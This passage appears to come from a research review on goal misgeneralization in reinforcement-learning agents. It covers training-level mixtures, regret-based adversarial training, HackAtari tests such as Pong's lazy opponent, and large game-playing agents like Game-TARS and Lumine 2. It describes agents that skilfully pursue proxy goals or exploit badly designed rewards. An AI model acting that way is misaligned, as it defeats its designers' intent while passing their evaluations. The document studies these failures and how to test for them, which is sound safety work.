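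The two studies seem to disagree about whether colour or shape matters more. Part of the explanation may be the colour channels, since an agent can find a yellow line through either red or green, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use only one channel. But the channels can't fully explain the disagreement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on a pure red line and offered them a yellow line and a red gem, and again about half went for each. They couldn't explain this result. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so perhaps the weight given to shape varied between seeds. Brown and Young's red cross and red diamond show that the particular shapes matter too, so neither study supports a general rule that agents follow colour or that they follow shape.

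The findings about seeds are easier to reconcile. The preferences in Brown and Young's mazes could be predicted from the training history, so seeds can't have determined most of them. Seeds can account for at most the error that remains after the prediction, which is about a fifth of the distance between guessing and the best possible scores. That limit includes the "neither" outcomes, so seeds could matter more for the choice between two objects. Findings averaged over dozens of agents, such as the persistence of early goals, are therefore fairly reliable. An evaluator would need several seeds before relying on a claim about one training history, such as blue diamonds followed by red crosses.

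Averages can also hide rare agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A third seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the researchers attributed this cycle to chance because all three preferences were very slight. An evaluator who checks hundreds of agents for inconsistent choices should expect a few to appear inconsistent by chance.

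Ramanauskas and Şimşek asked whether the largest AI models could have similar hidden outliers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs, but on two of the benchmarks, individual answers matched only moderately between seeds. The benchmarks measured skill rather than goals. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) is more relevant because its language models performed alike on familiar data whatever the seed, but on unfamiliar data some settled on a general rule while others kept switching between competing rules.

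The two outliers in *PolyPythias* also had sudden spikes in their training loss, which a developer could notice. Agent-439 showed no such warning sign because it navigated well, and only a test of its choices revealed the difference. If one agent in 512 behaves like this, an evaluator who trains 100 agents has an 82 percent chance of seeing none.

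## Measuring how much training variety the intended goal needs

An agent's preferences depend on the levels it trained on, so changing those levels may change its goal. An experimenter can vary the share of distinguishing levels in training, where pursuing the proxy reduces reward, and look for the share at which the agent switches to the intended goal. Drug trials similarly give groups of patients different doses and plot the response.

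If α is the share, the training levels follow the mixture

Λ_α = (1 − α) Λ_ordinary + α Λ_distinguishing

where each Λ is a level generator. The evaluator trains agents at several values of α, with several seeds for each, and keeps the network, the algorithm, the reward and the number of training steps the same. All the agents then play the same new distinguishing levels, and the evaluator plots their true return against α. Agents trained with α = 0 show what happens without any help, and agents trained with α = 1 show roughly the best return to expect. The shares that matter may be far below 1 percent, so it makes sense to space them by factors of ten. A low point on the curve indicates goal misgeneralization only if the agent's proxy return is high there.

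For any α above zero, the agent has already trained on levels like those in the test, so for this agent the test levels are held out but not altered. A high return therefore shows only that this training method had enough revealing levels, not that the agent would keep the goal after an unfamiliar change.

### The first curves

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. When that share was 2 percent, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often than when it was zero, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2 percent as preventing goal misgeneralization, which slightly overstates the original result. Nobody had tried a share between zero and 2 percent.

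In their maze game, Langosco and colleagues widened the region that could contain the cheese from the upper right corner alone to a region of size 16. The mouse did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese.

The CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* also widened the region where the coin could appear during training. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level. Widening the region this much changed most of the training levels, because the researchers placed coins at intervals of 10 percent of the level's length. The coin was at 80, 90 or 100 percent, so only about a third of the levels still had it at the very end.

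These experiments varied two quantities that are easy to confuse: the fraction α of training levels that distinguish the goals, and the average loss L from pursuing the proxy in each of those levels. An agent that pursues the proxy has an average training loss of αL. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels gives a small α and a fairly large L. Placing the cheese randomly in a region a few squares wide moves it in most levels, but a mouse that wanders near the corner will soon find it, so L is probably small. With invented numbers, an agent that loses 0.5 in each of 2 percent of levels loses 0.01 on average, while one that loses 0.01 in each of 75 percent of levels loses only 0.0075. A small average loss may be why the mouse relied on location for so long.

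In Monster Gridworld, the DeepMind researchers varied the length of the training episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as a random agent did. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept preferring shields, so the preference must disappear between 25 and 100 steps, but the researchers didn't test any lengths in that range.

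### Why 100 million levels didn't help

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained on many varied levels: 100,000 in Langosco and colleagues' experiments and about 100 million in the DeepMind researchers'. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so α stayed at zero. Extra levels gave the agents more practice at jumping but didn't train them to prefer the coin to the right-hand end.

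Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of 100,000 levels gives about 2,000 levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Including these levels improved learning of the intended goal more than a thousandfold increase in ordinary levels did.

### How a wrong goal can pass training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share may not be enough. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return over the training levels, but real training only gets close to the maximum. The paper models this by assuming that training can produce any policy whose expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

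Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to β. By the paper's Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, then at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy on the levels met after training, but its true return on those levels is more than βC below the best possible.

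The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy perfectly, which by definition is also perfect for the intended goal. In each distinguishing level, it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so it loses more than βC on average.

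For example, let the tolerance be 0.02 and let the policy lose 0.5 in every distinguishing level:

| Levels | Share that are distinguishing | Average loss | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | 0.005 | Yes |
| Training with more variety | 10% | 0.05 | No |
| After training | 90% | 0.45 | No |

The policy earns nearly the full return in training but loses almost half of the possible return afterwards. Levels on which it loses 0.5 could make up as much as 4 percent of training before it exceeded the tolerance. The theorem's condition is stricter because it has to cover losses of up to 1 per level.

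Theorem 1 shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass. A policy that perfectly pursues the intended goal also passes, and the theorem doesn't cover the network and the algorithm, which determine which of the two training produces. When α is zero, even perfect training can't rule out the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if the same behaviour is optimal for two goals throughout training, the result can be a fully capable agent with the wrong one.

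### Training against the worst levels

Training can minimise worst-case regret instead of averaging over a fixed set of levels. An adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns a true return within ε of the best possible on whatever levels it faces after training, as long as the adversary could have picked them. The share α doesn't appear in this result.

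Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy is perfect in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of levels, including the one it faces after training. In the numerical example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels, and the proxy-seeking policy would lose 0.5 on average, far more than the tolerance of 0.02.

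If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a mixture within η of the worst one, the agent's loss is at most ε + η. The converse of the theorem is also true. A policy that is within ε of the best on every mixture has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

Hidden information causes more trouble because it can make some regret unavoidable. If two mazes look identical but have the cheese behind different doors, no policy can be perfect in both. Suppose the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture is 0.3. Training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.3 in other mazes, so it could lose that much even where it can see everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined rule could fix this by continuing to reduce regret in the other mazes.

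The adversary has to maximise regret, because one that only looks for low returns stores unsolvable mazes, as it did in the corner game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low on unsolvable levels, because even the best policy fails, and on easy levels, because the agent already succeeds. Regret is highest on levels that are hard but solvable.

### Plain and adversarial training in three mazes

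Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three gridworlds: the corner game, the dish game, and Keys and Chests. They varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent and used 0 and 100 percent as references.

The plain method, domain randomization, draws a new batch of training levels from the mixture each round. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the first two games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. Each round ran 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps. If each copy got a new level every round, an agent in the corner game would have trained on about 1.6 million levels. About 16,000 of these would have been distinguishing levels if such levels made up 1 percent of the mixture, and 16 if they made up 0.001 percent.

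For adversarial training, the researchers used two methods that choose levels while the agent learns. The simpler one is a version of prioritized level replay, or PLR:

1. Draw new levels from the mixture, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

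The second method, ACCEL, adds an editing step. After each round of training, it makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and stores the result if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could make many variants of any distinguishing level it found.

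Both methods calculate the agent's regret by subtracting its latest average return from the best possible return in the level. The experiments used both the exact best return and a rough estimate of it, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level.

| Game | Share needed by plain training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
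| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares too small for plain training |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at much lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than plain training with the rough estimate |

About 16,000 distinguishing levels were too few for plain training in the corner game. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At the smallest share, it would have drawn only about 16 such levels in the corner game, but it could turn them into a large part of the agent's training. PLR can only repeat the levels it has drawn. Among the adversarial methods, PLR with the rough estimate needed the largest shares in the first two games.

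Theorem 2 sets no minimum share of distinguishing levels, but most of these methods had one. The theorem's adversary can pick any level, whereas PLR can only pick from levels the generator has produced. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it worked even with α = 0, because the edits supplied the distinguishing levels and α described only the generator. When each edited level was turned back into an ordinary one with probability 1 − α, ACCEL lost much of its advantage.

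Adversarial training took about twice as long as plain training for the same number of training steps, because the agent also had to play levels just to estimate its regret. Running plain training for longer doesn't seem to make up the difference. In the dish game, plain training at a share of 0.1 percent gradually recovered the intended goal after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, plain training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million, even though it had far more than double the steps. This comparison used only three seeds.

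### When the adversary misjudges regret

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the rough estimate. Suppose an agent spends its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one of the three chests in a distinguishing level. The estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so if the agent usually opens one, its estimated regret is zero. Ignoring discounting, the true regret is two chests. In an ordinary level, where chests are plentiful, the agent sometimes opens all three that its keys allow, so the estimate is about right.

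An adversary using this estimate will therefore tend to overlook the levels that matter most. In this game, the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than both plain training and PLR. ACCEL probably made the error worse because it filled the store with variants of the wrong levels.

In a complicated game, a developer could use something closer to the rough estimate than the exact one. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret can't be calculated in complex environments without the optimal policy, which isn't available. Its method instead favours "learnability", choosing levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This could work poorly for correcting a goal, because a mouse that always heads for the corner may never reach the cheese in some distinguishing levels, which would then rank as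 low as unsolvable ones. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

Better estimates alone may not be enough, because ordinary training can stop well before the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the usual guarantee that if they do reach one, and the reward meets certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

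### What else shifts the threshold

The 1 percent threshold in the dish game depends partly on how many copies of the dish's position the network receives. It received six, and only one of the cheese's position, to encourage it to learn the proxy. With one copy of each, plain training was fairly robust even at small shares. The extra copies made misgeneralization much more likely under plain training but had little effect on the adversarial methods. Because the threshold depends on the game, the input format and the training method, the 2 percent threshold from CoinRun can't be used to predict the threshold in another game.

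The distinguishing levels don't have to cover every position used in the test. In another experiment, the cheese in these levels was always within a small square around the corner, but in the test it could be anywhere. Adversarial training still produced the intended goal in some cases. Plain training did badly whatever the size of the square.

Training time matters too, possibly because agents learn the intended goal in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the corner game without inner walls, which is small enough to calculate regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and placed at random in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, ignoring the cheese. It then headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese where it could,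 and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. An evaluator who stopped the run early would have found an agent that ignored the cheese, despite the variety in its training.

Elliott and colleagues explain such stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower when a larger range of network parameters gives nearly the same regret. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, the switch from a simple policy to a more complex one with less regret comes at about n*, where

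n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Here δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and δG is the difference in regret. If the simple policy heads for the corner and the complex one for the cheese, δG is the average training loss αL from before. With an invented δλ of 20 and a loss of 0.5 per distinguishing level, the switch to the complex policy happens after about 3,200 episodes if 10 percent of levels are distinguishing, after about 43,000 if 1 percent are, and never if none are.

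This fits the dish game, where longer training helped at a share of 0.1 percent. The formula describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown, but in the experiments λ rose sharply as regret fell, as the theory predicts. Evaluators should measure the curve at several training lengths, because a threshold measured once may only reflect when training stopped.

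### Reaching the revealing levels and rewarding them correctly

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but training must be able to include levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and no edit can move it, the adversary can't find such a level. Someone still has to decide what can vary, and *Goal Misgeneralization* describes anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment as a core difficulty. In the sphere-visiting game, for example, the original developers suggested training with a wider range of partner bots, but this helps only once someone has thought of a partner that leads the agent astray.

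Outside a game, putting the agent in a situation that would reveal its goal may be too dangerous. The LessWrong post *adversarial training against goal misgeneralization is elk* considers training a second model to predict what the agent would do there, then penalising the agent if a classifier finds signs of the wrong goal in the predicted behaviour. This works only if the predictions are trustworthy. "Elk" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.

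The reward in distinguishing levels also has to be correct. This is easy when the reward is for touching cheese, but designers may make mistakes in rare situations they never considered. If the reward is wrong in 1 percent of levels and the agent appears to have high regret there, the adversary will keep selecting those levels, and the agent will practice the wrong task far more than under plain training.

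One possible response is to make the worst case account for uncertainty about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, minimising regret over a range of possible correlations between the training reward and the true reward. Another response is to use no reward in the revealing levels, as the ACE agent from Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun.

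## What scores on altered and unseen games show

Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew which proxy goal their mazes contained and how often it conflicted with the intended goal during training. Researchers who publish scores for dozens of games rarely know either of these things. Their scores can still show that an agent learned the wrong goal, but only if pursuing a proxy would earn a different score from pursuing the intended goal, and other measurements rule out a loss of skill.

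### New levels and new games in Procgen

The standard Procgen test can't separate the two goals because the same generator produces its training and test levels, so any proxy that matches the intended goal in training still matches it in the test. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) take CoinRun as a sign that varying layouts and artwork may not be enough to prevent misalignment.

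Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, split Procgen by game instead, using 12 games for training and the other 4 for testing. In one training game, BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In one test game, Ninja, the player jumps across ledges, dodges or destroys bombs, and collects a mushroom at the end, a goal that an agent could not have learned from BigFish.

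The researchers supplied that information by showing their model a few expert playthroughs of the new game. The model was a transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the sequence so far, and its parameters stayed fixed. Its returns rose with the number of playthroughs. To prevent simple copying, the researchers made the game repeat the previous action 20 percent of the time, regardless of the model's output. Even so, in Plunder the model did only about as well as a lookup table that copied the expert's action whenever the screen matched one in the playthroughs.

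These playthroughs came from the same level as the test, so following the expert's path and getting the mushroom required much the same moves. An evaluator could separate the two goals by moving the mushroom after the model has seen the expert play. The experiment is evidence that a model can pick up a new task from examples, but it doesn't show what goal the model learned.

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that works without an expert. The agent starts a new task with an empty memory, stores its own attempts, and retrieves relevant passages from them, favouring attempts with a high return. This worked in small gridworlds. In Procgen and simulated robotics, the agent scored higher than the other methods on held-out tasks, but none of the methods improved from one attempt to the next.

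The two results are compatible because an expert playthrough gives the agent both a route and a goal, which it would otherwise have to discover on its own. The lack of improvement is hard to interpret because an agent without a playthrough may lack the skill to reach a reward even once, or it may reach one and fail to work out what earned it.

### Making Atari games easier

An agent that fails in a harder game might fail only because of the extra difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They expanded HackAtari, which edits the memory of Atari games while they run, to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most variations simplify the game, such as by stopping the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road.

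The main experiment tested six learning algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. To check difficulty, human players were also tested on 15 of the games. The paper reports 128 players in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15.

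Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The agents' scores fell in most variations. IMPALA, the algorithm that held up best, still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

This is a useful control, though it measures more than difficulty. Everyone played the original first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People also kept learning during the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. A second group that played the original game twice would show how much practice contributes.

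Raw scores are also hard to compare across variations, because some variations offer more points. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stand still, IMPALA's score rises from about 167,000 to 878,000. An agent whose score stays the same in an easier variation may therefore have more regret than it had in the original game.

Delfosse and colleagues had added a different control in their 2024 experiments, which were smaller. They trained new agents on each variation, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores below are averages over three training seeds and at least three people:

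| Game and change | PPO in original | Same PPO in variation | PPO trained on variation | People in original | People in variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
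| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The two controls gave conflicting results in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. People found the variations much easier, but PPO scored nothing even when trained on them. Random play also scores nothing in both, so the agents trained on the variations probably never found a reward to learn from. A score of zero from the original agent is therefore weak evidence about its goal, because the same kind of agent couldn't learn the easier game in the training time it had.

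Kangaroo's reward is also a problem. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys earns points too. Blüml and colleagues cite the agents' preference for fighting over rescue as misalignment. If the designers wanted a rescue, though, the points for punching are a badly designed reward, like the targets in the boat race. Removing the monkeys is a weak test of the preference because it also removes what the agent supposedly prefers. A better test would place some harmless monkeys off the route to the joey and count how often the agent goes after them.

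Many of the other drops look like plain capability failures. In Boxing, all six algorithms scored between 77 and 99 in the original game and slightly below zero when the player's character was changed to red. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, which suggests that the pixel-based agents had lost track of what was on the screen. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right cut the score of DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari, from 4,173 to 475. It is hard to think of a goal that would match the intended one in the original game but conflict with it after such a small shift.

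When the cars in Freeway were stopped, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. An agent that has learned to step forward when a car passes could wait forever if the cars never move. It would be relying on a shortcut, a cue that happened to work in training, but it could still be trying to cross the road.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the best-known case because the shortcut is easy to describe. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball.

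In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again once the agent has hit it back. The ball behaves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is while it travels toward the agent, which is when the agent needs to know.

The scores below, from Blüml and colleagues, are the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. The last column gives the relative change by their formula, which first subtracts a random player's score. Delfosse and colleagues measured that score as −20.1 in the variation, and it is assumed to be the same in the original.

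| Algorithm | Original | Lazy enemy | Change above random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −87% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −72% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −95% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −90% |

By the same formula, the people in the 2024 study improved by 23 percent. That is a rise of only 1.5 points among a handful of players whose scores varied widely, so it mostly shows that the variation isn't much harder. PPO agents trained on the variation scored 18.1 in it, which is stronger evidence of this. Human Pong scores also rose in the larger 2025 study.

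The 2024 figures also show why the change in score matters more than the score itself. In the variation, where the opponent stops moving, people and PPO scored almost the same, at −12.2 and −12.6. But people had also been losing in the original game, while PPO had been winning it comfortably.

IMPALA's small drop could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So the game and its reward didn't make every agent learn whatever the others learned. Blüml and colleagues attribute much of this kind of resilience to network design. Their explanation is hard to check, because the main text says PPO used the same standard network as most of the other agents, while the appendix describes a network modelled on IMPALA's.

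### Whether a shortcut is a wrong goal

Delfosse and colleagues write that researchers call this kind of shortcut learning goal misgeneralization, and they give Pong and CoinRun as examples of it. The 2025 paper uses the term "misaligned" and describes agents "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". It argues that a player who had learned the real task would cope with an easier version, so a player who fails at it must have learned something else.

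The argument establishes that the agent learned something else, but that could be a different way of finding the ball or a different goal. Only a different goal fits the 2022 definitions. Langosco et al. and *Goal Misgeneralization* both require the agent to remain competent at something an evaluator can name as its goal, as the CoinRun agent does.

In Pong, the obvious candidate goal is "stay level with the opponent's paddle". The lazy enemy version is then a distinguishing level, because a paddle that stays level with a motionless opponent will miss most balls. By the returns test of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent would show goal misgeneralization if it followed the motionless paddle closely while losing. Neither HackAtari paper reports how closely the agent followed the paddle, and the scores would be much the same if it had moved aimlessly in the middle of the screen.

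Even perfect tracking might not meet the criteria in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which require near-optimal performance on a non-trivial task, because moving a paddle to a given height takes very little skill. The criteria also require that the agent could quickly learn to play without the cue. Training a new PPO agent on the variation doesn't test this unless a copy of the original agent is retrained for comparison.

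Langosco and colleagues' method of comparing likelihoods probably won't settle the matter either. The description "it wants to be level with the other paddle" is about as short as "it moves up when the other paddle is higher and down when it is lower", and both predict the same moves. In this respect the agent resembles a thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues treat as a borderline case.

The published evidence clearly shows that the Pong agent learned a shortcut policy, but it doesn't establish that the agent learned a wrong goal. "Capability failure" is the safer label, since no measurement shows the agent still doing anything well. The finding is still important, but counting every such drop in score as goal misgeneralization would exaggerate how often agents keep their skills and use them for a different goal.

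Instead of freezing the opponent's paddle, an evaluator could make it move away from the ball while the ball approaches the agent. An agent that follows the paddle would then also move away from the ball, and might do even worse than random play, as DeepMind's agent did when it followed the anti-expert. Recording the distance between the two paddles would supply the missing proxy return. Hiding the opponent also leaves agents unable to catch the ball, but it is less informative because an agent would probably fail whether it used the paddle as a cue or as a target. Maps of which pixels influence the network don't distinguish these two possibilities, because they highlight both paddles and the ball.

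### Agents trained on hundreds of games

The agents discussed so far each learned one game, or a dozen similar ones. Since 2025, several groups have each trained a single model on recordings of people playing hundreds of commercial games. These models take the screen image as input and use the same kinds of controls as human players, such as a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad, so they can attempt games they were not trained on.

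*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of play and reports a problem very like the one in Pong. When the instructions named the up arrow as the jump key, the model might still press the space bar, which is the jump key in many games. It also tended to keep pressing common keys such as W, which usually means "walk forward", regardless of the screen or the instructions. The paper calls this "behavioral inertia".

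The training data encouraged such habits, because more than 90 percent of the recorded actions repeated the one before. A model can therefore predict most actions by copying the last one. With ordinary training, a test version of the model predicted 59 percent of all actions correctly but only 12 percent of the non-repeated ones. The researchers then halved the weight of each further repetition in the training loss. Accuracy on non-repeated actions rose to 39 percent and the model completed more tasks when it played, even though its overall accuracy fell to 47 percent. Overall accuracy was therefore a misleading measure of which version played better.

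An agent that presses the space bar out of habit when only the up arrow works won't jump, whatever its goal, so this too is a capability failure. *Game-TARS* addresses this by randomly swapping keys in the training recordings and stating the new keys in the instructions, so the model has to read the instructions to press the right key. The paper's ablations, which remove or vary one part of the training at a time, cover the data, the amount of reasoning and the weighting of repeated actions, but not the effect of key swapping.

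The model showed considerable skill on unseen games. The researchers gave it four browser games with the basic rules and controls, and compared its best score from five runs with the best score from at least four people new to each game. Its best score beat theirs in a jumping game and a flying game. A best-of-five score shows what an agent can do, but not what it usually does. The model also outscored GPT-5 and two other general models of the time on almost every map of VizDoom, a shooting game.

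None of these games required the agent to depart from its usual play. In an endless-running game, for example, the goal is to keep running and avoid obstacles, as in many other games. A model that ignored its instructions and played the way people usually play would have earned about the same score.

The Minecraft results come closer to a test of goals, because one world allows many different tasks. The researchers used more than 800 tasks, each with its own written instruction. The model succeeded in 72 percent of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects and in 66 percent of combat tasks. But the researchers also prepared a separate starting scene for each task so that the agent could finish the task within 600 steps. An agent that starts beside a sheep, holding shears, may not need the instruction to choose the right action. Swapping instructions between scenes would show how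 much the agent relies on them.

Some failures caused by false beliefs could also be mistaken for a change of goal. When the researchers made *Game-TARS* reason before every action, its VizDoom score fell from 13.2 to 7.2. One main cause was that the model wrongly concluded it had already achieved something and stopped too early.

Google DeepMind (2025) built SIMA 2 around its Gemini language model to follow spoken or written requests in many games. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, notes that the developers also tested SIMA 2 in environments held out of training. Carrying out a request in an unfamiliar environment is good evidence of skill, but it is evidence about the agent's goal only to the extent that the agent would have done something else without the request. Each success rate therefore needs a comparison run with no request or a contrary one.

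*NitroGen* (2026) compares a model pretrained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games with models trained from scratch. On unseen games, the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52 percent higher in relative terms. A rise from 20 to about 30 percent would be an increase of that size. This comparison measures how much earlier training helps a model learn a new game. It doesn't show which goals the earlier training instilled, because the pretrained model might just learn faster.

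The most capable of these agents is Lumine 2, released in December 2026. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games and finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. The agent also finished that game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not in its training data, and made hours of progress in unseen titles such as Honkai: Star Rail. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were unseen, but the published material gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games.

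An agent can't finish a long story by luck, so the basic skills carried over. Zou concludes that controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle and that most recurring failures come from problems with memory and with learning during play. Phantom Liberty is a milder test than a new game, though, because it keeps the controls, interface and general rules of Cyberpunk 2077. In the terms used for Procgen, it lies between a held-out level and an unseen game.

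These achievements are weaker evidence about the agent's goal. Big commercial games usually mark the next story objective on the screen, so "finish the story" and "go to the marker" require nearly the same behaviour. Asking the agent to ignore the marker and explore a different part of the city could separate the two. The headline results for Lumine 2, like those for *Game-TARS* and SIMA 2, don't test the agent on instructions that conflict with its habits in this way.

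### A manual that contradicts the habit

Messenger, a family of small grid games, has a suitable design. The agent has to collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. A written manual describes each character's role. In one game, the plane might carry the message, the mage might receive it, and the dog might be the enemy. In the next, the dog might receive the message and the mage might be the enemy. The characters look the same in both games, so the agent can learn their roles only from the manual.

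Three characters can fill three roles in six ways. If the game ends at the first wrong contact, an agent that ignores the manual and guesses will succeed at most one time in six, which gives the evaluator a base rate. As in the mazes, the evaluator also needs to count how often the agent bumps into characters by accident.

Changing the characters' roles tests an agent's goal only if the new roles contradict a habit the agent learned in training. If each character played every role equally often in training, the agent has no such habit, and a high score mainly shows that it can read the manual. The evaluator has to create a habit first, for example by making the mage the recipient in nearly every training game. A test manual can then make the mage the enemy and the former enemy the recipient, while everything on the screen stays the same.

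An agent that still takes the message to the mage may be ignoring the manual or may never have learned to use one. A third set of games can help distinguish these explanations. It uses neutral characters, which played every role equally often in training, so the agent has no habit of associating them with a particular role.

| Usual roles | Mage and enemy exchanged | Neutral characters | Likely explanation |
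|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent follows the manual |
| Succeeds | Goes to the mage | Succeeds | The agent can use a manual, but the habit wins |
| Succeeds | Goes to the mage | Fails | The agent never learned to use the manual |
| Succeeds | Wanders or gets caught by either character | Succeeds or fails | The contradiction disrupted the agent's play |

The second row is goal misgeneralization under any competence-based definition, because the agent has the skills for the intended task and uses them to reach the wrong character. In the third row, the agent competently pursues the mage, which counts as goal misgeneralization under the returns test, but *Goal Misgeneralization* would call it a capability failure unless the agent could quickly learn to read the manual. The last row is a capability failure.

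An evaluator could also vary how often the mage is the recipient in training to measure how strong a habit must be before it overrides the manual. This would produce the same kind of curve as varying the share of distinguishing mazes. The method needs a written goal, so it wouldn't work in ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), have no written instructions.

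Evaluators could run a similar test on large game-playing agents without a new game. They could save a single Minecraft scene and load it repeatedly with different instructions, including one that goes against what players usually do there. A player holding an axe next to a tree will normally chop it down, so the instruction might be to leave the tree alone and pick the flower behind it. If the agent chops the tree, but picks the flower when the tree is removed, it understood the instruction well enough to carry it out but followed the habit instead.

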